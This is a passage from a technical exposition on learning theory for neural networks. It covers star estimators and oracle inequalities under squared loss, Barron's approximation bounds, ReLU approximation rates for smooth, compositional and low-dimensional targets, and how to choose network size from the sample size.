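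Mendelson's bound on the difficulty of learning with squared loss depends on how far the line from the best function in the class through the target continues before it reaches a tie. If it reaches a tie at λ times the distance to the target, the bound contains the factor λ/(λ − 1). In the example, the best function is max(0, x) and the line reaches the tie at |x|, where λ = 1/b, so the factor is 1/(1 − b). It is 2 for b = 0.5, 10 for b = 0.9, and 77 for b = 0.987.

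It is hard to say how often real problems are near a tie. Nobody can check this for a large network, because that would require knowing the target and the best weights. A fast rate for a fixed target is also of limited use if we don't know how many samples it takes before the rate applies.

### Letting the learner output an average

The slow rate applies only to proper learners, so one remedy is to let the learner output weighted averages of functions in the class. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the class. For the single unit, it consists of the functions a·max(0, x) + c·max(0, −x) with a and c non-negative and a + c at most 1. The best approximation to |x| + tx in the hull has a = 1/2 + t and c = 1/2 − t. These values change smoothly as t passes through zero, so the learner no longer has to choose one unit or the other. At t = 0, OPT also falls from 1/6 to 1/12.

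For larger classes the hull can be very large. For a class of hidden units, it is the set of one-hidden-layer networks with any number of units and a bound on the sum of the absolute output weights. Lee's bound on the number of examples needed to learn this hull is of order V/ε², up to logarithms, where V is the pseudo-dimension of a single unit. One factor of 1/ε arises because matching a member of the hull to accuracy ε can take about 1/ε units. The learner still needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, but its loss is compared with that of the best network in the hull, which is a better benchmark than the best single unit.

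The star estimator, which Jean-Yves Audibert introduced for finite classes, searches a much smaller set than the hull. It has two steps:

1. Find the function ĝ in the class with the lowest training loss.
2. Among all weighted averages of ĝ with one other member of the class, find the one with the lowest training loss.

In the example, the first step returns a weight near 1 or −1, more or less by chance. The second step can then add the unit of the opposite sign with a weight of about one half, which gives |x|/2. *Learning with Square Loss* (Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2015) proves that, for an arbitrary class, the training loss of every function h in the class exceeds that of the star estimator by at least 1/18 of the mean squared distance between h and the estimator on the sample. For a convex class the constant is 1, and the method reduces to ordinary least squares. The inequality ensures,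 as convexity would, that a function far from the output has a clearly higher training loss.

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013), in *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, obtained the corresponding rate with a different method, which splits the data into three parts. They use the first part to divide the class into small cells, the second to find the best-fitting function in each cell, and the third to combine these functions into a weighted average. For labels between 0 and 1, the excess risk is at most of order (V/n) log(n/V), whether or not the target is in the class. For some classes no learner can remove the logarithm, even when the target is in the class. The method is not practical for networks, because the bound on the number of cells grows roughly as n to the power V/2. In classification, by contrast, no learner can avoid the 1/ε² sample size in the agnostic setting.

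Averaging does not remove the slowdown for very large classes. Rakhlin and colleagues also considered classes whose metric entropy at distance ρ grows as ρ^(−p). For functions of d inputs with s bounded derivatives, p is d/s. When p is below 2, the best rate is the same whether or not the target is in the class. When p = 6, the error falls as n^(−1/4) if the target is in the class. For arbitrary targets, their method guarantees n^(−1/6), and for some classes no method can do better than n^(−1/5). The rate worsens gradually as the approximation error grows, and an approximation error below about n^(−1/4) does not change it. The class of networks with a single fixed-size architecture is far smaller than these classes.

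Zinchenko and Lishudi (2022), in *Star algorithm for NN ensembling*, tried the star estimator on neural networks. They trained several networks separately, froze them, and then trained one new network together with the averaging weights. For ReLU networks with a given number of non-zero weights, their bound on the excess risk is a term that falls as (log n)/n plus a term for imperfect training. However, the constant in the bound is huge because it contains the product over all layers, including input and output, of the number of units plus one. With ten inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, this product is about 220,000.

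On a small house-price dataset, with five frozen networks and one new one, the star method had a mean squared test error of 9.65, against 10.17 for a plain average of separately trained networks and 12.12 for a single large network with the same blocks. These are averages over five runs, with a spread between runs of 0.6 to 1.6, so the advantage over plain averaging is within the noise.

According to *Star algorithm for NN ensembling*, *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (2021) extended the star estimator to other losses. Mendelson's *An optimal unrestricted learning procedure* (2017) constructs an improper learner whose sample complexity is essentially the best possible for arbitrary classes and targets.

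Combining predictors also helps a little when the target is inside the class. *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression* (Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou, 2026) studies noiseless labels and counts a prediction as wrong if it misses the label by more than a fixed margin. The paper takes the median of three functions, each fitted exactly to a separate part of the data, much as a majority vote combines three networks in classification. This needs on the order of D/ε examples, where D is an analogue of the VC dimension for this loss, while for some classes every proper learner needs a further factor of ln(1/ε). The gain is only logarithmic because there are no ties when the target is inside the class.

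### The constant in front of the approximation error

Another way to get a fast rate is to keep the ordinary learner and weaken the guarantee, from a risk of at most OPT + ε to a risk of at most (1 + η)·OPT + ε for some fixed η > 0.

Lecué and Mendelson (2012), in *General nonexact oracle inequalities for classes with a subexponential envelope*, showed how much the constant in front of OPT affects the guarantee for the learner that minimises training loss. For a class of M bounded functions and squared loss, this learner's risk is at most (1 + η)·OPT plus a term of order (ln M)/(ηn). If the constant must be exactly 1, for some classes the extra term cannot be smaller than order √((ln M)/n). With 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and η = 0.1, these terms are 0.007 and 0.026, ignoring constant factors. The learner and its output are the same in both cases, but the first bound compares its risk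 with (1 + η)·OPT and the second with OPT.

In the tilted example, a learner that picks the wrong sign has an excess loss of about 2|t|/3. With σ² = 0.25, OPT is about 0.42, so η = 0.1 allows an excess loss of 0.042. The wrong sign is therefore acceptable for tilts up to about 0.06. For larger tilts, a few hundred examples are enough to find the sign.

A factor on all of OPT has the drawback of multiplying the noise too. If the target is in the class and the noise variance is 0.25, a bound of 1.1·OPT allows the learner to stay at a mean squared distance of 0.025 from the target, however many examples it gets. Lecué and Mendelson note that such a guarantee covers predicting the labels but not estimating the target.

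Squared loss makes it possible to put the factor on the approximation error alone. Write D(f) for the mean squared distance from a predictor f to the target. The difference between the loss of f and the loss of the target itself has mean D(f), and for bounded labels its variance is at most a constant times D(f). Up to constants and logarithms, the sample therefore estimates D(f) to within √(D(f)·V/n) for all f at once. For any positive η,

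√(D(f)·V/n) ≤ η·D(f) + V/(4ηn).

Let f̂ be the function with the lowest training loss and f* the best function in the class. Since f̂ fits the sample at least as well as f* does,

(1 − η)·D(f̂) ≤ (1 + η)·D(f*) + V/(2ηn).

With η = 1/3 this gives D(f̂) ≤ 2·D(f*) + 2.25·V/n. The last term shrinks at the rate V/n, up to logarithms, and the first term does not include the noise. The argument doesn't need convexity because it compares each predictor with the target, which is unique, rather than with the best member of the class, when another member may do almost as well. As η approaches zero, the first factor approaches 1 but the last term grows as 1/η, and choosing η to balance the two gives the square-root rate again.

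In the |x| example, the approximation error is 1/6, and a network that outputs zero for every input has exactly twice that error, 1/3. A bound with the factor 2 therefore guarantees nothing better than the zero network, however large the sample. If the approximation error were 0.001, the factor would add at most another 0.001.

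## How closely can a network match a target that is not a network?

A wide enough network with one hidden layer can come as close as we like to any continuous target on a bounded region. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved this result, the universal approximation theorem, in 1989. Widening the network can therefore bring OPT as close as we like to the noise.

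*Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) notes that the theorem does not give the number of units needed for a given accuracy. No single number works for all continuous targets, because for every ReLU architecture some continuous target oscillates too quickly for the network to approximate it to that accuracy. Quantitative results therefore bound the worst error over a restricted set of targets, such as those with limited oscillation or bounded derivatives.

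### Barron's theorem

Many functions of d inputs are sums of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector ω, which sets its direction and how fast it oscillates, and an amplitude f̂(ω), which is the Fourier transform of the function f at ω. Define

C_f = ∫ |ω| · |f̂(ω)| dω,

the total amplitude with each wave weighted by its frequency. A function that oscillates a lot has a large C_f.

*Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) proves that, for any distribution of inputs within a distance r of the origin, some network with one hidden layer of k sigmoidal units has a mean squared distance from f of at most (2rC_f)²/k. A sigmoidal unit applies a function that goes from 0 to 1 as its input grows. The difference of two ReLU units, max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1), is such a function, so 2k ReLU units achieve the same bound.

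The proof shows that a random choice of units works on average:

1. Pick a frequency ω with probability proportional to |ω|·|f̂(ω)|. Then f(x) − f(0) is the average, over these random picks, of cosine waves scaled so that their slope is at most C_f.
2. Each wave depends on x only through its position along one direction, and that position covers a length of 2r. A staircase whose rises and falls add up to at most 2rC_f can therefore imitate it. So f(x) − f(0) is also an average of single steps, each of height at most 2rC_f, and a steep sigmoidal unit can imitate a step.
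3. Draw k of these units independently and average their outputs. At every x the result has the right mean, and its variance is at most (2rC_f)²/k. The mean squared distance from f, averaged over the draws, is then at most (2rC_f)²/k as well, so at least one draw does that well.

Barron credits the sampling step to Bernard Maurey. The dimension d doesn't appear in this step because the variance of an average depends only on the size of the terms and how many there are.

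However, C_f can depend on d. For the Gaussian function exp(−|x|²/2), the amplitudes form a normal density, so C_f is the average length of a standard normal vector, which is at most √d. For a function that varies along only one direction, C_f doesn't depend on d. For functions of the distance from the origin other than the Gaussian, C_f is typically exponential in d, because the number of possible frequency directions grows so quickly.

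Even a moderate C_f can make the bound weak. With d = 100 and r = 1, the bound for the Gaussian is 400/k. But the Gaussian stays between 0.61 and 1 on that ball, so the constant 0.8 approximates it with a mean squared error below 0.04. The bound falls below 0.04 only when k exceeds 10,000.

A finite C_f also requires the target to have bounded first derivatives, but this is not sufficient. Barron shows that continuous derivatives up to order d/2 + 2 (rounded down) are sufficient on any ball, or order 12 when d = 20.

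### Why adjustable units help

Older methods, such as approximation by polynomials, splines or trigonometric series, choose k basis functions in advance and fit only the coefficients. Barron proved that for any such choice, with inputs uniform on the unit cube, there is a target with C_f ≤ C for which even the best coefficients give a mean squared error of at least order (C²/d²)·k^(−2/d).

When 2k mutually orthogonal waves of length one are projected onto the span of the k basis functions, the squared lengths of the projections add up to at most k. So at least one wave has at least half of its squared length outside the span, and no choice of coefficients can recover that part. In high dimensions there are exponentially many orthogonal waves of the same low frequency, and a fixed basis must include nearly all of them. A network can instead tune its units to the waves that the target contains.

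For d = 20, doubling the number of units halves Barron's bound on the squared error, but halving the lower bound for a fixed basis takes 2^(d/2) = 1,024 times as many basis functions.

In high dimensions, Barron's exponent is close to the best possible for one hidden layer. He reported that the worst-case squared error cannot fall faster than k^(−(1+2/d)), which is k^(−1.1) for d = 20. According to *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026), Siegel and Xu found the optimal exponent for networks of cosine units and for a family of conditions like Barron's but with other powers of |ω|. The 2026 paper extends the analysis to deep ReLU networks.

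Counting units or weights could make networks look more efficient than they are, because a weight with unlimited digits can hold unlimited information. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) counts bits instead. For a class of very smooth targets, the distance between the target and the best ReLU network with one hidden layer falls as (log W)/W² in any dimension, and counting bits makes this worse only by logarithmic factors. However, the condition that defines this class weights each wave by |ω|^(2(d+1)), where ω is the wave's frequency and d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs this factor is |ω|^42, so very few functions satisfy the condition.

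### Smooth targets and the curse of dimensionality

The other common restriction is on derivatives. A target on the unit cube has Hölder smoothness s = 1 if its value changes no faster than its input, smoothness 2 if the same is true of its first derivatives, and so on for higher whole numbers. If s = q + a, where q is a whole number and a is between 0 and 1, the derivatives of order q may change by at most |x − y|^a between inputs x and y. The definition also requires the function and these derivatives to lie between −1 and 1.

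We can estimate how many such targets there are by dividing the cube into cells of side ε^(1/s). There are about N = ε^(−d/s) cells, and in each one a target of smoothness s can have a bump of height about ε, up or down. Choosing the directions independently gives 2^N targets, any two of which differ by about 2ε somewhere. The metric entropy of the class, which is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to come within ε of every member, is therefore at least of order ε^(−d/s), and this order is exact. For s = 2 and ε = 0.1, ε^(−d/s) is 10 when d = 2 and 10 billion when d = 20. Statisticians call this exponential growth in d the curse of dimensionality.

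Any architecture that approximates all these targets needs at least as much metric entropy as the set of targets, up to constants. If two targets differ by more than 3ε at some input and each has a network within ε of it, then the two networks differ by more than ε at that input. So the architecture contains at least as many ε-separated functions as there are 3ε-separated targets.

The metric entropy of ReLU networks with width m, depth L and weights between −1 and 1 is of order m²L² log m, by a result of Weigutian Ou and Helmut Bölcskei. Since W is about m²L, this equals WL log m, which is essentially the order of the VC dimension of ReLU networks. Setting it equal to ε^(−d/s) shows that the worst-case error cannot be smaller than order

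(m²L² log m)^(−s/d).

Nagler proved that ReLU networks reach this limit for every s and d, with any combination of width and depth and with no weight larger than 1 in absolute value. The constants grow only polynomially with d. Letting the weights grow as a power of the width would not improve the rate. The rate is also optimal for weights of unlimited size, unless the depth grows faster than any power of the width. That case is open.

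The error in this theorem is the largest gap between network and target at any input, so its square is an upper limit on the approximation error measured as a mean squared distance. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022) showed in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* that, for Hölder targets and uniform inputs, requiring accuracy only on average does not reduce the necessary network size by more than logarithmic factors.

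For other classes, it matters a great deal whether we measure the largest gap or the average error. Achour and colleagues considered targets of two or more inputs that never decrease when an input increases. Such targets can jump along complicated boundaries. Networks of threshold units can make the average error on these targets as small as we like, but they cannot guarantee a largest gap below 1/2, however many units they have.

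Both kinds of bound describe the worst target in a class, and a particular target may be much easier to approximate. For example, the function |x| has smoothness only 1, but two ReLU units match it exactly.

### How the ReLU construction works

Researchers prove upper bounds for smooth targets by building a network that approximates a piecewise polynomial. The basic construction divides the cube into K^d cells of side 1/K and replaces the target in each cell with its Taylor polynomial around one corner. The polynomial uses all derivatives of order below s, and its error is of order K^(−s).

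For s = 2 the polynomial is linear, with one value and d slopes per cell, and its error is at most d/(2K²). With two inputs, this bound is 0.01 at K = 10, which means 100 cells and 300 stored numbers. With 20 inputs, the same bound requires K = 32, which means 32^20 cells, or about 10^30.

The network then has four jobs to do for a given input x.

To find the cell that contains the input, a subnetwork for each coordinate computes a staircase function that rounds the coordinate down to the nearest multiple of 1/K. Because a ReLU network is continuous, it uses steep ramps in place of the jumps between stairs, so its output is wrong in thin strips along the cell boundaries.

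The network then looks up the Taylor coefficients, which it stores as digits inside its weights and extracts layer by layer, much like the network in the lower bound on the VC dimension. This step accounts for most of the network's size, and it is where Nagler improved on earlier work. With s = 2 and K = 100, each value must be accurate to about 1/10,000. Neighbouring values can differ by 1/100, a hundred times the required accuracy, so storing each value or each difference separately takes several digits. But the second differences, meaning the changes in the difference from one step to the next, are only of order 1/10,000. Nagler's network stores these with one digit each and recovers the values by repeated summation. For larger s it uses higher differences.

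Reading binary digits from a continuous function needs very steep ramps, since 0.0111… and 0.1000… are almost equal but start with different digits. Ou and colleagues avoided this by writing the zeros and ones in base 3. Strings that start with 0 then have values of at most 1/6, and strings that start with 1 have values of at least 1/3, so a ramp of slope 6 can rise from 0 to 1 between them, however long the strings are.

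**Evaluate the polynomial.** This needs products, and products follow from squares because uv = 2((u + v)/2)² − u²/2 − v²/2. Yarotsky found an efficient way to compute squares. Three ReLU units can form a tent function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the interval from 0 to 1. Feeding the tent into itself j times over doubles the number of teeth each time. Writing τ_j for the result with 2^j straight pieces,

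x² ≈ x − τ_1(x)/4 − τ_2(x)/16 − … − τ_r(x)/4^r.

The right-hand side is the piecewise linear function that agrees with x² at all multiples of 2^(−r). Its error is at most 4^(−(r+1)), which is less than one in four million with ten tents. A network with one hidden layer would need about a thousand units to produce as many pieces.

To correct the errors near the boundaries, the construction evaluates the network at 2d + 1 slightly shifted copies of x and takes the median. The shifts run along a diagonal, so at most d copies fall in a bad strip, and the median always lies between two good values. Several earlier constructions smoothed one coordinate at a time, which multiplies the width by 3^d. For d = 20, that is a factor of about 3.5 billion, compared with 41 copies here.

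### From Yarotsky to the exact rate

Reaching the limit took most of a decade. Yarotsky showed in 2018 what very deep networks of constant width can do for s up to 1, and in 2020 he and Anton Zhevnerchuk extended this to all s. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, used wide networks with mostly zero weights. In 2021, Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer showed that the zeros were unnecessary, and Jianfeng Lu and colleagues gave a single bound for both width and depth. Zuowei Shen and colleagues found the exact rate for s up to 1 in 2022. Later improvements came from Yang in 2025, from Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, and from Ou and Bölcskei.

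The table follows Nagler's comparison and leaves out constant factors.

| Result | Smoothness s | Width | Depth | Largest weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarotsky | up to 1 | constant | L | not tracked | L^(−2s/d) |
| Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk | any | constant | L | not tracked | L^(−2s/d) |
| Schmidt-Hieber | any | m², mostly zero weights | log m | 1 | m^(−2s/d) |
| Kohler and Langer | any | m | log m | not tracked | m^(−2s/d) |
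| Lu and colleagues | whole numbers | m log m | L log L | not tracked | (m²L²)^(−s/d) |
| Shen and colleagues | up to 1 | m | L | exponential in L | (m²L² log m)^(−s/d) |
| Yang | any | m | L | at least exponential in L | (m²L²)^(−s/d) |
| Nagler and Langer | any | m | L, plus a factor if L is much larger than m | m | (m²L²)^(−s/d) |
| Ou and Bölcskei | 1, one input only | m | L | 1 | (m²L² log m)^(−1) |
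| Nagler | any | m | L | 1 | (m²L² log m)^(−s/d) |

The last few steps removed only logarithmic factors, but the weight sizes in the table matter for learning because the metric entropy of a class of networks grows with the logarithm of its largest weight. Weights that are exponential in L therefore make the class larger than the approximation requires, so a learner needs more examples.

### What it costs to halve the error

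At fixed depth, the number of weights W grows as the square of the width m, so the error falls as W^(−s/d), apart from the logarithm, and halving the error takes 2^(d/s) times as many weights. At fixed width, W grows only in proportion to the depth L, so the error falls faster, as W^(−2s/d), and halving it takes 2^(d/(2s)) times as many weights.

| Inputs d | Smoothness s | Factor on W at fixed depth | Factor on W at fixed width |
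|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 20 | 20 | 2 | 1.4 |

The logarithm slightly reduces the number of weights needed. With d = 20 and s = 2, a wide network with a million weights has to grow to about 700 million, rather than a billion, to halve its error.

Adding layers can reduce the error for a given number of weights, but the advantage comes from storing information in the weights' digits, and a slight change in the target can change a leading digit. If the weights have to vary continuously with the target, the error cannot fall faster than W^(−s/d) at any depth, according to an older result that Achour and colleagues recount. The approximation theorem guarantees that good weights exist but does not show that training will find them.

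The table also shows that smoothness can compensate for dimension. This helps explain why the rate in Barron's theorem seems to escape the curse of dimensionality. Achour and colleagues cite a bound by Philipp Petersen and Felix Voigtlaender showing that the metric entropy of Barron's class is at least of order ε^(−2d/(d+2)). A Hölder class has the same exponent when s = 1 + d/2. For 20 inputs, Barron's class is about as small by this measure as the class of functions with 11 bounded derivatives.

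The input dimension d still affects the error when the target is analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Lai, Sun and Wang, 2026) shows that the error can then fall as m^(−CL) for some constant C, so depth matters far more than width. But this rate requires a width of roughly L^d, which is 10^20 for 20 inputs and a depth of 10. For networks of constant width, the paper's bound on the error falls only as exp(−C·L^(1/(d+2))).

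### Targets made of simple parts

If smoothness were the only helpful property of real targets, approximating a target with thousands of inputs would be infeasible. But a target may also be a composition of simple functions, which could make the problem manageable. Schmidt-Hieber assumes that the target is a composition in which each component depends on only t of the variables it receives. For example, a function of three inputs might have the form h(g₁(x₃), g₂(x₂)), where g₁ and g₂ take one variable each and h takes two. An additive model, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), is also a composition. Its outer function depends on all d values, but it is a sum, which is infinitely smooth and very easy for a network to compute.

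A network can approximate such a target by approximating each component with a subnetwork and connecting the subnetworks in the same way as the components. The size it needs then depends on the hardest component, the one with the largest ratio t/s, instead of on d/s. Nagler and Langer show that if each component magnifies errors in its inputs by at most a factor of C, the error after each level is at most C times the error before it, plus the error of the new component.

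Suppose a target combines 20 inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one number remains. This takes 19 functions of two variables in five levels. If each function has smoothness 2 and C = 2, the final error is at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 times the error of a single component, so each component has to be 31 times as accurate as the final answer. With t/s = 1, that makes each subnetwork about 31 times as large. For an error of 0.01, and with all other constants set to 1, the whole network needs about 19 × 31 × 100 ≈ 59,000 weights at fixed depth. A general target with 20 inputs and smoothness 2 would need 100^10 = 10^20 weights. Each halving of the error doubles the size of the compositional network and multiplies the size of the general one by 1,024.

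A rough component can make a composition less smooth than the components before it. If an inner function has smoothness 1 and the next one behaves like a square root near zero, the composition can have smoothness of only 1/2 where the inner function is zero. Schmidt-Hieber's bounds use an effective smoothness that accounts for this.

The network's designer does not need to know the composition, because a fitted network can adapt to it automatically, as *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?* (2022) explains. Schmidt-Hieber proved results of this kind, as did Kohler and Langer for fully connected networks. Methods with a fixed basis can't always adapt. For targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), Schmidt-Hieber proved that wavelet estimators can learn no faster than a rate that still slows as the full dimension d grows.

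It is less clear whether real targets are compositional. Schmidt-Hieber calls it "conceivable" that many problems on which networks do well have this structure. The assumption is hard to test directly because it concerns an unknown function.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The inputs may also have fewer degrees of freedom than coordinates. For example, photographs of one object from different angles have many pixels but lie on a surface with only a few dimensions. The network then has to be accurate only on or near that surface. If the surface has dimension p, it meets only about K^p of the K^d cells, so p replaces d in the exponent of the error.

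A network can number the cells of the full cube in order, but there is no simple rule for numbering only the cells that a curved surface passes through. Earlier constructions handled this with very wide networks whose weights were mostly zero. Nagler and Langer built a fully connected network that memorises up to about m²L² relevant cells and their coefficients. They also proved that a single class of networks that works for every surface of dimension p needs a metric entropy of order ε^(−p/s)·log(1/ε), so a logarithmic factor is unavoidable.

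Real data rarely lie exactly on a surface. Nagler and Langer's theorem allows for this, as long as the cells are at least about three times as wide as the typical distance from the surface. If the inputs stray from it by up to 0.01 and the target has smoothness 2, the cells can be as narrow as 0.03. The error can then fall to about 0.03², or 0.001, with a network of the size that the surface's low dimension requires. For smaller errors, the network also has to approximate the target in directions away from the surface, and its size starts to depend on the full dimension d.

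Both kinds of structure can occur together. A component deep inside a composition receives the outputs of earlier components, and these may lie near a low-dimensional set even if there are many of them. Nagler and Langer's theorem covers this case by measuring the dimension separately at every level. They cite experiments by Alessio Ansuini and colleagues, who found that the outputs of hidden layers in trained deep networks typically concentrate near low-dimensional sets.

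## How are the two bounds combined, and how large should the network be?

A larger network can get closer to the target, but a given sample determines its weights less precisely. For least squares, an oracle inequality combines both effects. Up to constant factors, a trained network's mean squared distance from the target is at most the approximation error plus the architecture's metric entropy divided by the sample size n. This bound is smallest when the two terms are roughly equal, so the best network size grows with n, unless the target is itself a network of the architecture.

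Until the early 1990s, most researchers studied one of the two terms at a time. Niyogi and Girosi (1994), in *On the Relationship Between Generalization Error, Hypothesis Complexity, and Sample Complexity*, asked how large a network must be and how many examples it needs. They answered both questions for networks of radial basis functions, whose units compute a function of the distance between the input and a centre.

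In this section, "error" without a qualifier means the mean squared distance from the target, which is the risk minus the noise.

### Deriving the oracle inequality

Suppose the labels are y_i = g(x_i) + ξ_i, where g is the target and the ξ_i are independent normal noise with variance σ². Let f̂ be the network with the lowest training loss and f* the network closest to the target. Let ‖h‖² be the average of h(x_i)² over the n sample inputs.

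1. **Compare the training losses.** Since f̂ fits the sample at least as well as f*, the average of (f̂(x_i) − y_i)² is at most the average of (f*(x_i) − y_i)². Substituting for y_i and cancelling the ξ_i² terms gives

   ‖f̂ − g‖² ≤ ‖f* − g‖² + (2/n) Σ ξ_i (f̂(x_i) − f*(x_i)).

   The last term is what f̂ gains by fitting the noise.

2. **Bound the gain from noise.** For a network f chosen before seeing the labels, the average of ξ_i (f(x_i) − f*(x_i)) has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖f − f*‖/√n. But f̂ depends on the noise, so we have to allow for the luckiest network. If the architecture contained only N networks, the largest of N normal variables would rarely be much more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero. The last term is then at most about 2σ‖f̂ − f*‖·√(2 ln N/n).

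3. **Absorb it into the left-hand side.** For any a and b, 2ab ≤ a²/4 + 4b². With a = ‖f̂ − f*‖, the last term is at most ‖f̂ − f*‖²/4 + 8σ² ln N/n. Since ‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ 2‖f̂ − g‖² + 2‖f* − g‖², rearranging gives

   ‖f̂ − g‖² ≤ 3‖f* − g‖² + 16σ² ln N/n.

4. **Replace the infinite class by a finite list.** An architecture contains infinitely many networks, so we use a list that comes within a small distance ρ of each of them, and the metric entropy takes the place of ln N. Rounding f̂ to the list costs an extra term of order ρ. The metric entropy of a ReLU network with bounded weights grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ, so ρ can be very small.

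5. **Move to new inputs.** So far the inequality covers only the inputs in the sample. If the functions are bounded, their mean squared size on new inputs is at most about twice that on the sample, plus another term of the order of the entropy over n. This holds for all networks of the architecture at once.

Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, state the result as follows. Let A be the approximation error, H the metric entropy at distance A, and R the largest absolute value that the target or any network of the architecture takes. Then

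expected error ≤ C(1 + σ² + R²)·(A + (H + 1)/n),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the architecture, the target or n. R has to be finite, so a designer who knows the range of the target clips the network's output to that range.

The name refers to an imaginary oracle that knows the target and picks f* directly. The learner's error is at most a constant times the oracle's error, plus an H/n term because the learner has to find a network from data. The constant in front of A makes the bound weak for a fixed architecture that fits the target badly, as in the |x| example with squared loss. It matters less here because A approaches zero as the network grows.

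### Growing the network until the terms match

As the network grows, the approximation term falls and the entropy term rises. If both terms equal v at some size, the bound at that size is 2v. At any smaller size the approximation term is at least v, and at any larger size the entropy term is at least v. So no size gives a bound below v, and matching the terms gives a bound at most twice the smallest possible.

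Suppose the approximation error falls as W^(−p) and the entropy grows in proportion to W. The terms match at W = n^(1/(1+p)), and the error is then of order

n^(−p/(1+p)).

This exponent is always smaller than 1. A fixed architecture that contains the target has an error of order 1/n, so the rate is slower when the target requires a growing network. Smoother or simpler targets have a larger p, which brings the rate closer to 1/n.

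### An example: learning x²

Suppose the target is x², x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the labels have noise of variance 0.01. The learner uses a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which computes a continuous function made of k straight pieces. Such a function has 2k free parameters: k slopes, k − 1 breakpoints and one starting height.

On a piece of length 1/k, the best straight line has a mean squared error of 1/(180k⁴). The best lines on neighbouring pieces happen to meet, so the network can produce all of them together. For the estimation error we can use the classical count for least squares, in which each parameter adds about σ²/n. The total is then

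1/(180k⁴) + 2k × 0.01/n.

With 1,000 examples and k = 4 pieces, the two terms are 2.2·10⁻⁵ and 8·10⁻⁵. Their total, 1.0·10⁻⁴, is the smallest for any k. Three pieces give 1.3·10⁻⁴ and ten give 2.0·10⁻⁴. The terms are closest to equal at k = 3, where the total is about a quarter larger than at k = 4. For n examples, the best k is about (n/0.9)^(1/5), and the error is then about 0.026·n^(−4/5).

| Examples | Best k | Error at the best k | Error at k = 4 | Error at k = 4 if the target has 4 pieces |
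|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.0·10⁻⁴ | 1.0·10⁻⁴ | 8·10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 10 | 2.6·10⁻⁶ | 2.3·10⁻⁵ | 8·10⁻⁷ |
| 10 million | 26 | 6.4·10⁻⁸ | 2.2·10⁻⁵ | 8·10⁻⁹ |

The last two columns show the same network trained on x², which is outside the architecture, and on the four-piece target, which is inside it. With 1,000 examples the errors are nearly the same, because most of each error is estimation error. With 100,000 examples, the error on x² is 28 times larger, and it levels off near 2.2·10⁻⁵ however many more examples the learner gets. Letting the network grow removes this limit, but a hundred times more data then divides the error on x² by only 40, compared with 100 for the four-piece target.

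### Targets in Barron's class

*Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (Barron, 1994) balances the two bounds this way for the targets of Barron's approximation theorem, those with a finite C_f. There, each input coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and |ω| in the definition of C_f is the sum of the absolute values of the frequency's coordinates.

A network with one hidden layer of k sigmoidal units has k(d + 2) + 1 weights. Barron rounds each weight to a grid whose spacing shrinks as a power of n. The number of possible values per weight is then also a power of n, so each weight adds a multiple of ln n to the logarithm of the number of networks. Together with the approximation theorem, this bounds the error by a constant times

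C_f²/k + (kd/n) ln n.

The two terms are equal at k = C_f·√(n/(d ln n)), where their sum is 2C_f·√((d ln n)/n). The bound holds for noisy labels in a known interval, including yes-or-no labels, and for noiseless labels.

If the unknown constants and C_f are all 1 and there are 20 inputs, then with a million examples the bound is smallest, at 0.033, for a network with about 60 units and 1,300 weights. With 100 million examples, the best network has about 520 units and 11,500 weights, and the bound is 0.0038. The number of examples per weight rises from about 760 to 8,700. Baum and Haussler's rule of ten examples per weight keeps this ratio fixed because it fixes the accuracy at 90%. Here the accuracy improves as the sample grows, so each weight has to be known more precisely.

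Apart from the logarithm, this bound shrinks as n^(−1/2) for any number of inputs d. Methods that fit only the coefficients of k fixed basis functions have a worse exponent on this class whenever d is at least 3. Their approximation error is at least of order k^(−2/d) for some targets, and fitting k coefficients to noisy labels adds an error of about k/n, so their worst-case error shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)). For 20 inputs, that rate is n^(−1/11), and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many examples, compared with about four times as many under Barron's bound.

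The number of inputs, d, can still affect the bound through C_f, which is exponentially large in d for many functions of the distance from the origin and for many products of one-variable functions, g₁(x₁)·g₂(x₂)·…·g_d(x_d). Barron suggests that networks with more layers may do better on some of these functions.

Deep networks can improve the exponent slightly. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible error for Barron's class is

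n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)).

This follows from the same balance. With W nonzero weights, the deep networks in the paper have an approximation error of order W^(−(1+2/d)), so p = 1 + 2/d. For 20 inputs, the exponent is 0.524 instead of 0.5, which lowers the error by a factor of about 1.4 with a million examples. For two inputs, it is 2/3 instead of 1/2. A matching lower bound, for uniform inputs and normal noise, shows that no learning method can have a better exponent, so Barron's bound from the 1990s was already close to the limit in high dimensions.

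The deep networks in this proof have depth of order (log n)², and most of their weights are zero. The learner has to find the best-fitting network over all choices of which weights are zero, so the theorem does not apply to ordinary training.

### Smooth targets

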